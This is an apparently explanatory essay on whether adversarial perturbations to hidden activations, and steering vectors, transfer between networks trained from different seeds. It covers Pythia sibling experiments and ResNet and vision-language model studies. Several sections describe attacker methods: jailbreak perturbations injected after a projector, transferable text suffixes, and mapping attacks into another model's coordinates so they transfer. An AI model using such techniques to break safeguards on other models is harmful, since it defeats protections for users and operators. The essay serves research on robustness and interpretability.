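They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values dominate. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike didn't remove the effect. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work.

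The most likely remaining cause was the optimiser, Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight and so ties training to the axes in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not depend on the axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both runs reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

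Adam could make the coordinate axes special in every network trained from a different seed without giving the same axis the same role in each. A symmetry argument (not from these papers) suggests that these special axes can't help an unmodified attack transfer on average. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, and the initial weights for every coordinate come from the same distribution, so training is as likely to produce a given model as a copy with its residual stream coordinates in any other order.

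As calculated earlier, a random reordering brings the average transfer ratio down to zero when the entries of the loss gradient average zero. LayerNorm makes them average zero because it subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the loss. A small perturbation optimised on one Pythia model should therefore have an average transfer ratio of about zero across Pythia models trained from other seeds, however strongly Adam favours the axes. The ratio for an individual model could still be positive or negative.

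### Nine Pythia models

McCann compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. The rotations fitted between the models were on average 31.99 from the identity matrix, versus 32.00 for a random rotation. McCann also used sparse autoencoders to test whether these rotations made the models' activations interchangeable.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent another network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes which directions are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds them up to rebuild the activation vector. The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse than that.

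McCann trained autoencoders on the seed 1 model and applied them to the other models at seven places in the network. The table gives the range of averages across those places.

| Measure | Without rotation | After the fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation between a feature's activity in seed 1 and in another seed | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
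| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

Without rotation, explained variance was negative at every location from the third of the six layers onward. Rotating the hidden states with a single matrix for each pair of models at each location corrected most of this, so much of the mismatch must be a difference in coordinates.

The recovery in explained variance is limited evidence of a good match, because reconstruction is an easy test. On a smaller model, McCann gave the autoencoder random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it still explained 94–98% of their variance. A rotation can therefore score well just by matching the main directions in which activations vary. The correlations in the table are a stricter test because they compare individual features on the same text, and even after rotation they stayed below 0.5 on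 average. They are probably the better guide to whether an attack that depends on particular features would transfer.

McCann's conclusion that siblings compute the same function up to a rotation is too strong for language models of this size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions became more alike early in training, then moved apart and slowly came together again, but the smaller models never fully reconverged. Frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", converged more reliably than rarer words.

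### A bracket-matching model

McCann's smaller model has two layers, a 64-dimensional stream and about 104,000 parameters. Its input is a sequence of three kinds of brackets. At each position, it outputs the current symbol, the number of brackets still open and whether the sequence has been valid so far.

McCann trained two groups of five models. In one group, four models used frozen copies of the fifth's trained input and output weights, so the five were not trained independently. The models in the other group shared no weights.

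| Group | Distance of the fitted rotation from the identity | Explained variance without rotation | Explained variance after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared input and output weights | 9.4 to 10.7 | Negative | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Nothing shared | 10.80 to 11.25 | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |

A random rotation in 64 dimensions would be about 11.31 from the identity. For a rotation at distance D from the identity in d dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy is 1 − D²/(2d). This average was between 0.11 and 0.31 for the models that shared their first and last matrices and between 0.01 and 0.09 for the others. If two models differed only by such a rotation, the average cosine would also equal the average transfer ratio of small attacks spread evenly over all directions. Sharing the two matrices would therefore restore some transfer, but not much for a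 typical direction.

The siblings also differed in ways that a rotation doesn't explain. In the group with shared weights, McCann replaced the output of each of ten components with its average value, one component at a time, and measured how much the loss rose. Before comparing models, McCann searched for the reorderings, rescalings and rotations that brought their weights closest together. The models' outputs were almost identical, but the effects on loss in one model still had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in another, so the models relied on their components to different degrees.

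### Drift within one training run

Coordinates also change as a single model trains. McCann compared a middle layer of one Pythia model at step 3,000 and at the final step, 143,000. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.907 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. Rotation raised the second figure to 0.73.

The fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity, which McCann describes as about half of the difference between seeds. But the average cosine was 0.72, so most directions moved only moderately. An attack spread evenly over all directions might therefore transfer fairly well between the two checkpoints, even though the autoencoder failed. The average cosine counts every direction equally, but reconstruction depends most on the directions with the largest activations. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls the checkpoint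 result the most dubious part of the experiment because it covers one model, one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

The bracket model shows that a fitted rotation's distance from the identity can be misleading on its own. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000 of one run, the fitted rotation at the input was 10.4 from the identity, almost as far as a random one, yet the autoencoder explained at least 90% of the variance there without any rotation. This is probably because the model's inputs consist of nine meaningful symbols and six position signals, so they vary along at most 15 of the 64 directions. The data don't constrain the rotation in the other 49, so the fit can rotate them arbitrarily.

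A fitted rotation can therefore look random partly because the activations don't constrain it. The result for Pythia holds despite this, because autoencoders failed badly without rotation at most layers. But the lack of constraint is a reason to give more weight to tests of what the rotation does than to its distance from the identity.

### Steering vectors from another seed

Steering vectors test how a model responds to a change in its activations, so they are closer to an attack than reconstruction is. McCann built each vector by subtracting the average activation for one set of inputs from the average for a contrasting set, then added it unchanged to the activations of models trained from other seeds.

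In the bracket models with shared input and output weights, three vectors gave three different results:

| What the vector was meant to do | What happened in the other models |
|---|---|
| Shift the reported number of open brackets | Almost exactly the same effect as on the source, with a ratio of 1.02 at strength 2 |
| Stop the model from reporting invalid sequences | A similar effect, but only at about four times the strength |
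| Amplify the signal for closing brackets | A fall in accuracy of 18 percentage points at a strength that had no effect on the source |

The first result follows from the models' shared readout matrix, which converts the stream into a depth count. A change along the directions this matrix uses has the same effect in all five models. The other two vectors probably act more through the layers before the readout, which each model learned separately.

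For Pythia, whose models share no weights, McCann built three vectors on seed 1 from sets of 20 sentences: one for positive or negative sentiment, one for a choice between names, and one for large or small numbers. McCann measured their effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the vector. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the probabilities move apart. Across all the vectors and strengths, the divergence was 1.8 to 10 times as large in the other models as in seed 1.

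An attacker who wanted only to disrupt the output would have achieved more than full transfer, as the transfer ratio defines it. But a steering vector is meant to change the output in a particular way, and KL divergence doesn't measure whether the output changed that way. A sentiment vector could make the text more positive, more negative or incoherent, and the divergence would be large in all three cases.

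McCann's measurements don't establish that the Pythia vectors steer in the opposite direction, which is how the post explains the "inverted" transfer it reports. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish an effect from its reverse. In the bracket model, a vector had no effect on its source, so there was no effect to reverse. Consistent inversion would also be evidence against a random rotation, which should reverse a vector's effect only about half the time.

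### A random vector can disturb more and steer less

A simple way to check whether a vector steers a model or only disturbs it is to add a random vector of the same length to the same model. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, did this with GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made a steering vector by subtracting the model's layer 20 activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". Multiplied by ten, the vector made the model's text noticeably angrier.

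As a control, Turner and colleagues generated a random vector and scaled it to match the length of the anger vector at each position in the text. They ran dozens of prompts through the model with the anger vector, with the random vector and with neither. The random vector changed the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did, but it seemed to have no effect on the kind of text the model wrote. A random vector ten times as long did change the text, but left it about as coherent.

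Their result offers a simple explanation for McCann's. If two Pythia models differ by a nearly random rotation, a steering vector from one is close to a random vector in the other. We should then expect it to disturb the output more than it did in its original model, but to lose its intended effect.

The explanation still needs testing, because McCann doesn't report a random-vector control. Without one, part of the 1.8 to 10 could come from differences in scale. If seed 1's activations were larger than those of the other models, a vector built on seed 1 would be larger relative to their activations. Using each of the nine models as the source in turn would show whether seed 1 is unusual.

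The control vector's length also matters. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested vectors meant to help models solve school mathematics problems in different languages. Models averaged 65.87 with these vectors and 62.43 with random vectors of the same length, and the intended vectors did better in 10 of 12 languages. Another comparison in the paper gave every random vector a length of 1, so some of the difference there could come from length. Unlike KL divergence, the mathematics score directly measures the vectors' intended effect.

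The obvious next step for Pythia is to rotate each steering vector into the other model's coordinates before adding it. McCann recommends this, predicts that it will work, and describes the prediction as qualitatively confirmed. But the evidence given is that unrotated vectors failed to steer, and McCann reports no test of rotated vectors on Pythia. Such a test would need to measure the steered property, such as sentiment, as well as KL divergence. If rotation works, the vector should disturb the output about as much as it did in its source model and change the sentiment in the same way.

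### A match that a random rotation should not allow

Another of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with the claim of a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model and matched every direction in one decoder's dictionary with the most similar direction in another's. At the middle layers, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.91 to 0.93 with no rotation applied.

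If the models' features differed by a random rotation, the best matches should have been far worse. McCann's dictionaries had 4,096 directions, eight for each of the 512 dimensions, and the closest of that many unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.16. Even a much larger dictionary would give only about 0.2.

McCann says this happens because the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder has to rebuild activations in the coordinates of the model it was trained on, so if those activations rotate, the directions needed to rebuild them must rotate too.

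The match may be high because all the autoencoders started from the same random weights. Dictionary directions that changed little during training would then match across models regardless of what the models had learned. McCann doesn't say how the autoencoders were initialised. If they were retrained from different random weights and the match fell to about 0.16, the high figure would be an artefact of the shared starting weights, and the random rotation would remain plausible. If the match stayed near 0.9, the models would share many directions, and the failure of the encoders would need another explanation.

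This is one reason to treat McCann's results as promising rather than established. They also come from a single author and from models with at most 71 million parameters, far smaller than widely used language models. In the post, McCann asks readers to scrutinise especially the claim of a random rotation.

### Slightly preferred axes

The best evidence against a completely random rotation comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families and matched each residual stream coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in another, allowing for a flipped sign. They then measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching, and repeated the process after randomly rotating one model's residual stream.

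With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. One of these was with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The correlation for that pair was higher, at 0.30 with the original axes, but rotation reduced it by a similar amount.

De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of siblings through training at five Pythia sizes, including the 70-million-parameter version that McCann used. At the start, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end it was between 0.009 and 0.017, and most of the increase came late in training. The advantage therefore seems mainly learned.

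They suggest that Adam may be responsible, though they have not tested this explanation. Units inside a layer can become similar across models, as some do in convolutional networks. If Adam causes a few of those units to supply most of a stream coordinate's input, the coordinate could come to behave like them.

An advantage this small is compatible with a nearly random rotation. A correlation of 0.27 means that the best-matching coordinate accounts for about 7% of the variance, compared with about 6% after a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best-matching rotation, which scored much higher than the original axes in every comparison. Most of what the models share is therefore not aligned with individual coordinates, which fits McCann's account.

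McCann's own tests could easily have missed a preference this weak. A random reordering of 512 coordinates would also be about 32 from the identity, and its eigenvalues would be spread almost as evenly as those of a random rotation. McCann found that the fitted rotations were on average 29.6 from the nearest reordering, and attributes the small improvement over 32 to the search itself, since some reordering will always be a little closer by chance.

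That explanation may be incomplete. By the formula above, a distance of 29.6 means that each coordinate had an average cosine of 0.144 with its match. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.135, and a one-to-one matching can't average more than that. The fitted rotations therefore seem slightly closer to a reordering than random ones would be, as de Varda and colleagues' results would predict. But if McCann's search also allowed sign flips, chance could account for nearly all of the 0.144.

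The difference between a random rotation and a nearly random one matters little to an attacker. De Varda and colleagues' score pairs each coordinate with its best match in the other model, while an unmodified perturbation applies each number to the coordinate in the same position. An attacker who knew the best reordering for two Pythia models could reorder the perturbation to match. If the models differed only by McCann's fitted rotation, this would raise the average transfer ratio for small attacks spread evenly over all directions from almost zero to about 0.14.

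## How the answer depends on the layer

Inputs and outputs have the same meaning across networks trained from different seeds, but ordinary training doesn't give the layers in between a shared meaning. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on where the attacker adds it, although transfer doesn't simply become less likely with depth.

### The two ends

A network's inputs and outputs have the same meaning regardless of its training seed. In an image classifier, the first input number is always the brightness of the same pixel, and if the training labels list trucks tenth, the tenth output score is always the truck score. The same is true of language models, which read and predict tokens from the same vocabulary whatever the seed.

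A perturbation to the output scores therefore means the same thing in each network. Subtracting 0.4 from the score changes it from 0.3 to −0.1 in both the lighting network and its rotated twin. Networks actually trained from different seeds would respond less uniformly because they differ in confidence. Adding 5 to the truck score changes the answer to truck if the leading class is 4 points ahead, but not if it is 6 points ahead. An attacker who can change the scores directly has little need for a transferable attack, but the case illustrates full transfer.

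The labels fix the axes of the output scores, but they don't determine which axes the last hidden layer uses, because rotating that layer and adjusting the classifier's weights to match gives the same scores. If two networks were identical except for a random rotation at every hidden layer, with the weights adjusted to compensate, the transfer ratio would be 1 at the input, about 0 on average at every hidden layer, and 1 at the scores.

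The same vector can mean different things to different models even before the first transformer layer. Soft prompts enter a language model at that point, and in experiments by Gupta and colleagues they failed to transfer between independently developed models. Those models differ in much more than their coordinates, so other differences may have contributed, but depth can't explain the failure.

Hidden layers still represent position in the same way across seeds. A convolutional layer keeps a grid of image positions, and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. A perturbation to the activations for the top left of an image, or for the third token, therefore reaches the right place in a network trained from another seed, even if it pushes the activations there in the wrong direction.

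### Why some attacks at layer 1 transferred

Gupta and colleagues found that attacks at layer 1 of their ten ResNet18s occasionally transferred to some extent, and they suggest that the networks' activations had not yet diverged as much there. That can't be the whole explanation, because the symmetry argument about residual stream coordinates also applies to channels. Training is as likely to produce a given network as a copy of it with the channels in any other order. Even if two networks learned exactly the same 64 filters, an unmodified attack would still apply nearly every value to the wrong channel. If layer 1 attacks transfer on average, some part of their effect must not depend on the order of the channels.

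A short calculation shows what can survive. Let g be the gradient of the target class's score at layer 1, with one entry for each channel and position. The best small attack under an L2 limit points along g. Now suppose a sibling differs only in having its C channels in a random order, the same at every position. The average transfer ratio is

C × (sum over positions of ḡ²) / (sum of all squared entries of g),

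where ḡ is the average of g over the channels at one position. Here is a layer with two channels and two positions:

| | Left of the image | Right of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | −1 |

An attack equal to g raises the source's score by 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 14 and the score of a sibling with swapped channels by 6. The average over both channel orders is 10, so the average ratio is 10/14, or 0.71. A uniform shift of the whole layer accounts for 1 of that 10, and the difference between left and right accounts for 9.

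This suggests two other explanations for the result at layer 1. Both are inferences that Gupta and colleagues did not test.

- **A shift common to all channels.** Adding the same amount to every channel has the same effect whatever their order. Batch normalisation wouldn't cancel the shift, because at test time it subtracts averages stored during training.
- **Shared image positions.** Early channels respond to simple features such as edges. A large perturbation could strengthen responses along the outline of a truck and so give the later layers a truck-shaped pattern, even if it strengthened the wrong channels. The formula doesn't fully capture this, because it covers only small perturbations.

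Both effects also require the siblings' later layers to respond similarly to the surviving pattern, which is more likely if the siblings have learned similar filters. So Gupta and colleagues' explanation could still be part of the answer.

Chance may also matter more at layer 1, which has only 64 channels, because transfer ratios vary more in narrow layers.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the saved perturbations before adding them to a sibling:

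| Change to the perturbation | What a large fall in transfer would mean |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the channels, in the same way at every position | Channels with the same number had similar roles |
| Subtract the average over channels at each position | The attack relied on a shift common to all channels |
| Keep only that average | The attack relied on differences between channels |
| Shuffle the positions, in the same way in every channel | The attack relied on shared image positions |
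| Use the same L2 length at every layer | Layer 1 had benefited from a larger budget |

Subtracting or averaging also shrinks the perturbation, so the researchers would need to rescale it to its original length. The channel shuffle is the most informative test. If the symmetry argument is right, shuffling the channels should make no difference on average over many pairs of siblings. None of these tests requires training another network.

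### Similarity across seeds, layer by layer

In image classifiers, similarity scores between networks trained from different seeds generally fall from layer to layer, as expected if the networks diverge with depth. Whether a lower score means an attack will transfer less well depends on which differences between the networks don't affect the score.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared ImageNet networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds, using two ResNets and two VGG networks. At each convolutional layer, they mapped one network's activations to the other's with a reordering of channels, a rotation and an unrestricted linear map, and measured how well the mapped activations correlated with the other network's. All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. The rotation did nearly as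 well as the unrestricted linear map, and the reordering did worse than both.

Of the three scores, only the one after reordering depends on the axes. In ResNet18 it ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers, and from 0.15 to 0.58 when Kapoor and colleagues first randomly rotated one sibling's channels. The original axes seem to have scored about 10% to 202% higher than the rotated ones, which would make the score about three times as high at one layer. Kapoor and colleagues describe these percentages as drops, but a positive score can't drop by more than 100% without turning negative.

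They used only the value at the centre of each channel's grid, so their method assumes that siblings share image positions. To justify this, they cite earlier work in which the best spatial shift between two networks was usually close to zero. That finding also supports the idea that a spatial pattern could survive at layer 1.

Training may contribute little to the high similarity of the earliest layers. Kapoor and colleagues found that training changed this similarity only slightly and sometimes reduced it. They attribute this to early layers computing nearly linear functions of the image even in untrained networks. Two sibling networks may be similar at layer 1 mainly because their activations there are still close to the same input pixels.

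In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained two small convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, each from ten different sets of initial weights. For every layer, they computed the distance between the activations for each pair of 1,000 test images, then measured how much of the variation in these distances two networks of the same design shared. The shared variation fell with depth, to 44% in one design and 71% in the other. It fell about as much when they trained the networks on entirely separate images of the same classes.

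Reordering a layer's units doesn't change these distances, and rotating the layer hardly changes them. The fall therefore reflects a difference in how siblings arrange images, which no change of coordinates can remove. Most of the fall came from how images are arranged within each class. In the last layer of the first design, siblings shared 88% of the variation in distances between class averages. The labels seem to fix the broad arrangement of the classes but constrain the positions of individual images much less.

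The decline isn't always steady. In ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement was lowest, at 62%, in the first fully connected layer and rose to 84% in the last hidden layer.

Transformers follow a different pattern. Kapoor and colleagues found that similarity between vision transformers declined with depth, and that similarity after reordering units was no higher on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones. For Pythia-160M language models trained from different seeds, similarity after a rotation stayed high at every depth.

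Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, most of them from 50 seeds each. They compared each head's table of attention between tokens with the most similar table in the same layer of a model with the same configuration but a different seed. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 at layer 1, fell to about 0.70 at layer 5 and then rose again.

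They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Two networks' streams can have a high CKA even if their axes are completely different. Attention tables don't depend on the stream's axes, because their rows and columns are tokens. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves every table unchanged.

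| Measure | Pattern with depth | Ignores reordering | Ignores rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, after reordering | Falls in image networks | Yes | No |
| Kapoor and colleagues, after rotation | Falls in image networks, stays high in Pythia-160M | Yes | Yes |
| Mehrer and colleagues, distances between images | Falls, with a recovery in AlexNet | Yes | Almost |
| Bali and colleagues, attention tables | Lowest in the middle layers | Yes | Yes |
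| Bali and colleagues, CKA of the residual stream | Higher than for the heads | Yes | Yes |

All of these measures ignore the order of the units or heads, but an unmodified attack depends on that order. The measures are therefore a better guide to how well an attack would transfer if it were first converted to the sibling's coordinates. For image classifiers, they suggest that converted attacks would transfer best in the early layers.

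Even that may be optimistic for the deeper layers. Kapoor and colleagues also tested 17 sets of unusual images, such as altered photographs. Early layers stayed about as similar across networks as they were on ordinary photographs, but later layers became less similar. An activation attack also pushes a layer outside its usual range, so networks trained from different seeds may match less well under attack too.

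### Skip connections carry one set of axes through many layers

Residual connections, also called skip connections, add a block's input to its output unit by unit, giving x + F(x). If a network stores a feature in channel 7 before the block, the feature stays in channel 7 afterward unless the block cancels it. If a network trained from another seed stores the same feature in channel 40, it likewise tends to stay there. The mismatch between the two networks' channels is then the same before and after the block.

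ResNet18 has four stages of two blocks, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Within a stage, the layers joined by skip connections must share the same channel order. Between stages, the skip connection passes through a small learned convolution, so the order can change. Two networks that are identical except for channel order could therefore differ by up to four unrelated reorderings along the main path, rather than a new one at every layer.

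This makes it more important to know how Gupta and colleagues numbered the layers they attacked. If they counted the first convolution and then whole blocks, layers 1, 5, 7 and 9 belong to four different stages. If they counted every convolution, layers 1 and 5 both belong to the first stage and have their channels in the same order. They also have the same number of activations, so the same L-infinity limit allows the same L2 length. In that case, neither a change in channel order nor a smaller L2 limit could explain why attacks transferred better at layer 1 than at layer 5. More likely causes would be that the siblings' later layers respond less similarly to a change at layer 5, or that a pattern across the image has less effect there.

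A transformer has a single residual stream running through all its layers, and an exact twin must rotate it the same way at every layer. The mismatch can therefore be complete at the first layer and not grow in later ones. This fits McCann's measurements on Pythia-70m, where the rotations between siblings looked random on average across seven places in the network.

Bali and colleagues suggest that skip connections might push the residual stream towards arrangements that are stable across seeds. That could explain similar geometry but not shared axes, because skip connections only link layers within the same network.

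### An attack that transferred from inside a vision-language model

Gupta and colleagues also found a hidden layer where attacks did transfer. They used vision-language models in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, a projector converts these into the language model's vector space, and the language model processes them alongside the text.

Image jailbreaks optimised on pixels had failed to transfer between such models. Gupta and colleagues instead optimised a perturbation to an image's vectors just after the projector, against the language model alone. These perturbations transferred to other models.

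This seems to contradict their similarity measurements. They ran 100 CIFAR-10 images through the models and found that no two models had similar activations just after the projector, which is where the attack transferred from. By the final layer of the language model, activations were highly similar between models built on the same language model.

This is probably because the measurement and the attack depend on different parts of the network. Similarity after the projector measures whether two projectors represent an image in the same way. An attack added after the projector bypasses it, so its effect depends mainly on how the language model processes the perturbation.

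For example, suppose two models share the lighting network's readout, (1, −1), but for the same picture one projector produces (0.7, 0.4) and the other (0.4, −0.7). The perturbation (−0.2, +0.2) lowers both scores by 0.4, so the transfer ratio is 1 even though the cosine between the two projector outputs is 0.

A perturbation after the projector also resembles a soft prompt, since both supply vectors directly to a language model. Soft prompts transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model but not between independent models. If the same is true here, attacks after the projector should transfer well between vision-language models built on the same language model and poorly between those built on different ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the language models' activations being sufficiently aligned, which is compatible with this explanation.

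Text attacks on these models suggest a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some evidence that the suffixes transferred better to models with the same language model, but little evidence that the vision encoder mattered.

The near-perfect final-layer CKA scores add little to this. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that when test images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two networks separate the categories in the same way, and CIFAR-10 has ten categories. The average cosine is more useful here because it compares the actual vectors.

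The usual result can therefore reverse, because a perturbation to a hidden layer transfers if the models share the layers after it, even when a perturbation to the pixels doesn't transfer because each model has its own projector. However, models built on the same language model share trained weights, so this gives no reason to expect transfer between networks trained from different seeds.

### Input attacks that aim at a hidden layer

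The choice of layer also matters for input attacks designed to disrupt a hidden layer, but for a different reason. The target network computes its own activations from the altered image, so the two networks don't need to share axes.

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues changed an image so that its activations at a chosen layer moved towards those of an image from another class. They called this the Activation Attack, although it changes only pixels. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on a DenseNet-121 made a ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong class 75% of the time, compared with 43% for the best standard attack they tried.

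The best layer for transfer was deep in DenseNet-121 but in the middle of VGG19. On ImageNet, however, early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 worked better. For a given source network and dataset, the pattern across layers was the same for each target network tested. An attacker could therefore find a good layer by testing on a network of their own.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), started from an existing adversarial image and increased the change it caused in one layer's activations, keeping the direction roughly the same. They used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, as Gupta and colleagues later did. Attacking layer 4, on a scale from 0 to 6, worked best and reduced the accuracy of three other architectures to between 30% and 38%, compared with 34% to 45% for a strong standard attack.

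Huang and colleagues could also choose a nearly optimal layer without testing any target network. They attacked each layer in turn, measured the disturbance throughout the source network, and picked the last layer where the disturbance still peaked.

Middle layers were good targets for input attacks on ResNet18, even though activation attacks at the hidden layers after layer 1 hardly transferred between ResNet18 networks trained from different seeds. Both results can hold because a middle layer can represent features that many networks learn, such as a texture, while each network stores those features in different channels.

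Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, took this approach down to single channels. They found that an earlier attack on a whole layer of VGG16 strongly disturbed only a few related channels and left about 83% of them largely unaffected. They instead trained a separate image-altering network for each of 40 channels at layer 18, and tested the results on 41 other ImageNet classifiers. The table shows how often the altered images changed the target network's answer:

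| Target networks | Best earlier attack | One altered image | Any of ten altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% |

Nakka and Alahi conclude that the convolutional networks have similar underlying units. For their experiment to work, an image pattern that disturbs one VGG16 channel only has to disturb something important in the other network, even if the units have different numbers or don't match one to one. They didn't test other layers because of the computing cost, so their results don't show whether layer 18 is the best choice for single channels.

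The ten ResNet18s would allow a direct comparison of the two routes. An attacker could alter an image to disturb a middle layer of one network, record the change in that layer's activations, and add that change directly to the same layer of a second network. The altered image should often fool the second network too, but the recorded change should mostly fail if the two networks use different axes.

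## Mapping a perturbation into the other network's coordinates

An attacker who knows how two networks' coordinates are related can convert an activation attack before using it. If the target's activations are Q⁻¹ times the source's, the perturbation δ has to become Q⁻¹δ. Between exact twins this restores the whole effect, at any layer and for an attack of any size. The twin multiplies its activations by Q and then runs the source's later layers r, so its output is

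r(Q(Q⁻¹a + Q⁻¹δ)) = r(a + δ),

which is what the attacked source produces.

The lighting network's rotated twin stores (h₂, −h₁) where the original stores (h₁, h₂). To convert a perturbation, the attacker swaps its two entries and then flips the sign of the second, so (−0.2, +0.2) becomes (+0.2, +0.2). The converted attack lowers the twin's score by 0.4, the same drop the original attack causes in the original network, whereas the unconverted attack had no effect on the twin.

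For real networks, the attacker has to estimate the map by running the same inputs through both networks and fitting a function to the pairs of activations. A fitted linear map often includes a constant, giving b ≈ Ma + c. Only M applies to a perturbation, because c cancels in the difference between the attacked and original activations.

### Perturbations and gradients convert differently

The effect of a small perturbation is its dot product with the gradient. If a change of coordinates shrinks the perturbation along some axis, it must stretch the gradient along that axis by the same factor to keep the effect the same. So we convert perturbations with Q⁻¹ and gradients with Qᵀ. For a rotation, the two matrices are equal, so the difference is easy to overlook.

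It matters for the sibling that stores (0.1h₁, h₂) and compensates with the readout (10, −1). Here Q⁻¹ divides the first entry by ten, while Qᵀ multiplies it by ten:

| Change added to the sibling | L2 size | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| The original attack, (−0.2, +0.2) | 0.28 | −2.2 |
| The attack converted by Q⁻¹, (−0.02, +0.2) | 0.20 | −0.4 |
| The attack converted by Qᵀ, (−2, +0.2) | 2.01 | −20.2 |

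Only the perturbation in the second row reproduces the original effect of −0.4, but it is not the most harmful attack on the sibling. An attacker can find that one by converting the source's gradient, (1, −1), into the sibling's coordinates, which gives (10, −1), and building a new attack from the result. With an L2 limit of 0.28, the new attack lowers the sibling's score by 2.8.

### What happens to the size limit

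Reordering the entries of a perturbation doesn't change their values, so its L2 and L-infinity sizes stay the same. A rotation preserves the L2 size but can change the L-infinity size. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (−0.2, +0.2) into a vector with a single nonzero entry of magnitude about 0.28, which exceeds an L-infinity limit of 0.2.

The problem grows with width. Take an attack on 512 activations in which every entry is at the limit ε, as in the fast gradient sign method. Its L2 length is ε√512, or 22.6ε. A random rotation spreads this length over the new axes roughly like draws from a bell curve with standard deviation ε. About a third of the entries then exceed the limit, and the largest is typically about 3.2 times the limit. (The usual rough formula, √(2 ln 512), gives 3.5, which is slightly too high at this width.)

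The attacker can bring the attack back within the limit in several ways. The shares below assume a small attack, a random rotation of 512 activations, and a source gradient whose entries follow a bell curve.

| What the attacker does | Share of the harm that remains |
|---|---|
| Shrinks the whole converted attack until its largest entry fits | About 31% |
| Cuts every entry that is too large down to the limit | About 68% |
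| Keeps the signs and sets every entry to the limit | About 80% |
| Converts the gradient and builds a new attack from its signs | About 100% |

So an L-infinity limit does little to hinder an attacker who has both the source's gradient and the map. But a test that only shrinks the converted attack could make a perfect map look poor.

A map that stretches the activation space can change a perturbation's size. One alternative is to measure the perturbation δ relative to how much the activations normally vary in its direction, as √(δᵀC⁻¹δ), where C is the covariance matrix of the activations in the same coordinates as δ. Any invertible linear map leaves this number unchanged, provided C is invertible.

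### Tests that carried an effect across

According to the abstract of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, "aligning representation spaces restores transfer" for image jailbreaks on vision-language models and for attacks on the hidden activations of language models. The abstract gives no figures and does not specify whether "aligning" means fitting a map. In the 2025 version, Gupta and colleagues did not fit a map. They got transfer by choosing models whose representation spaces were already aligned, such as fine-tuned versions of one Llama model.

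Three other groups did fit maps, all between different language models and mostly to carry steering vectors.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, mapped steering vectors between models of different sizes within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. They fitted a linear map between the two models' output embeddings for 100,000 tokens, without using hidden activations, and then applied it to steering vectors from hidden layers. The embeddings can be paired because models in one family share a vocabulary. They are related to hidden states because a language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its last hidden state with that token's output embedding.

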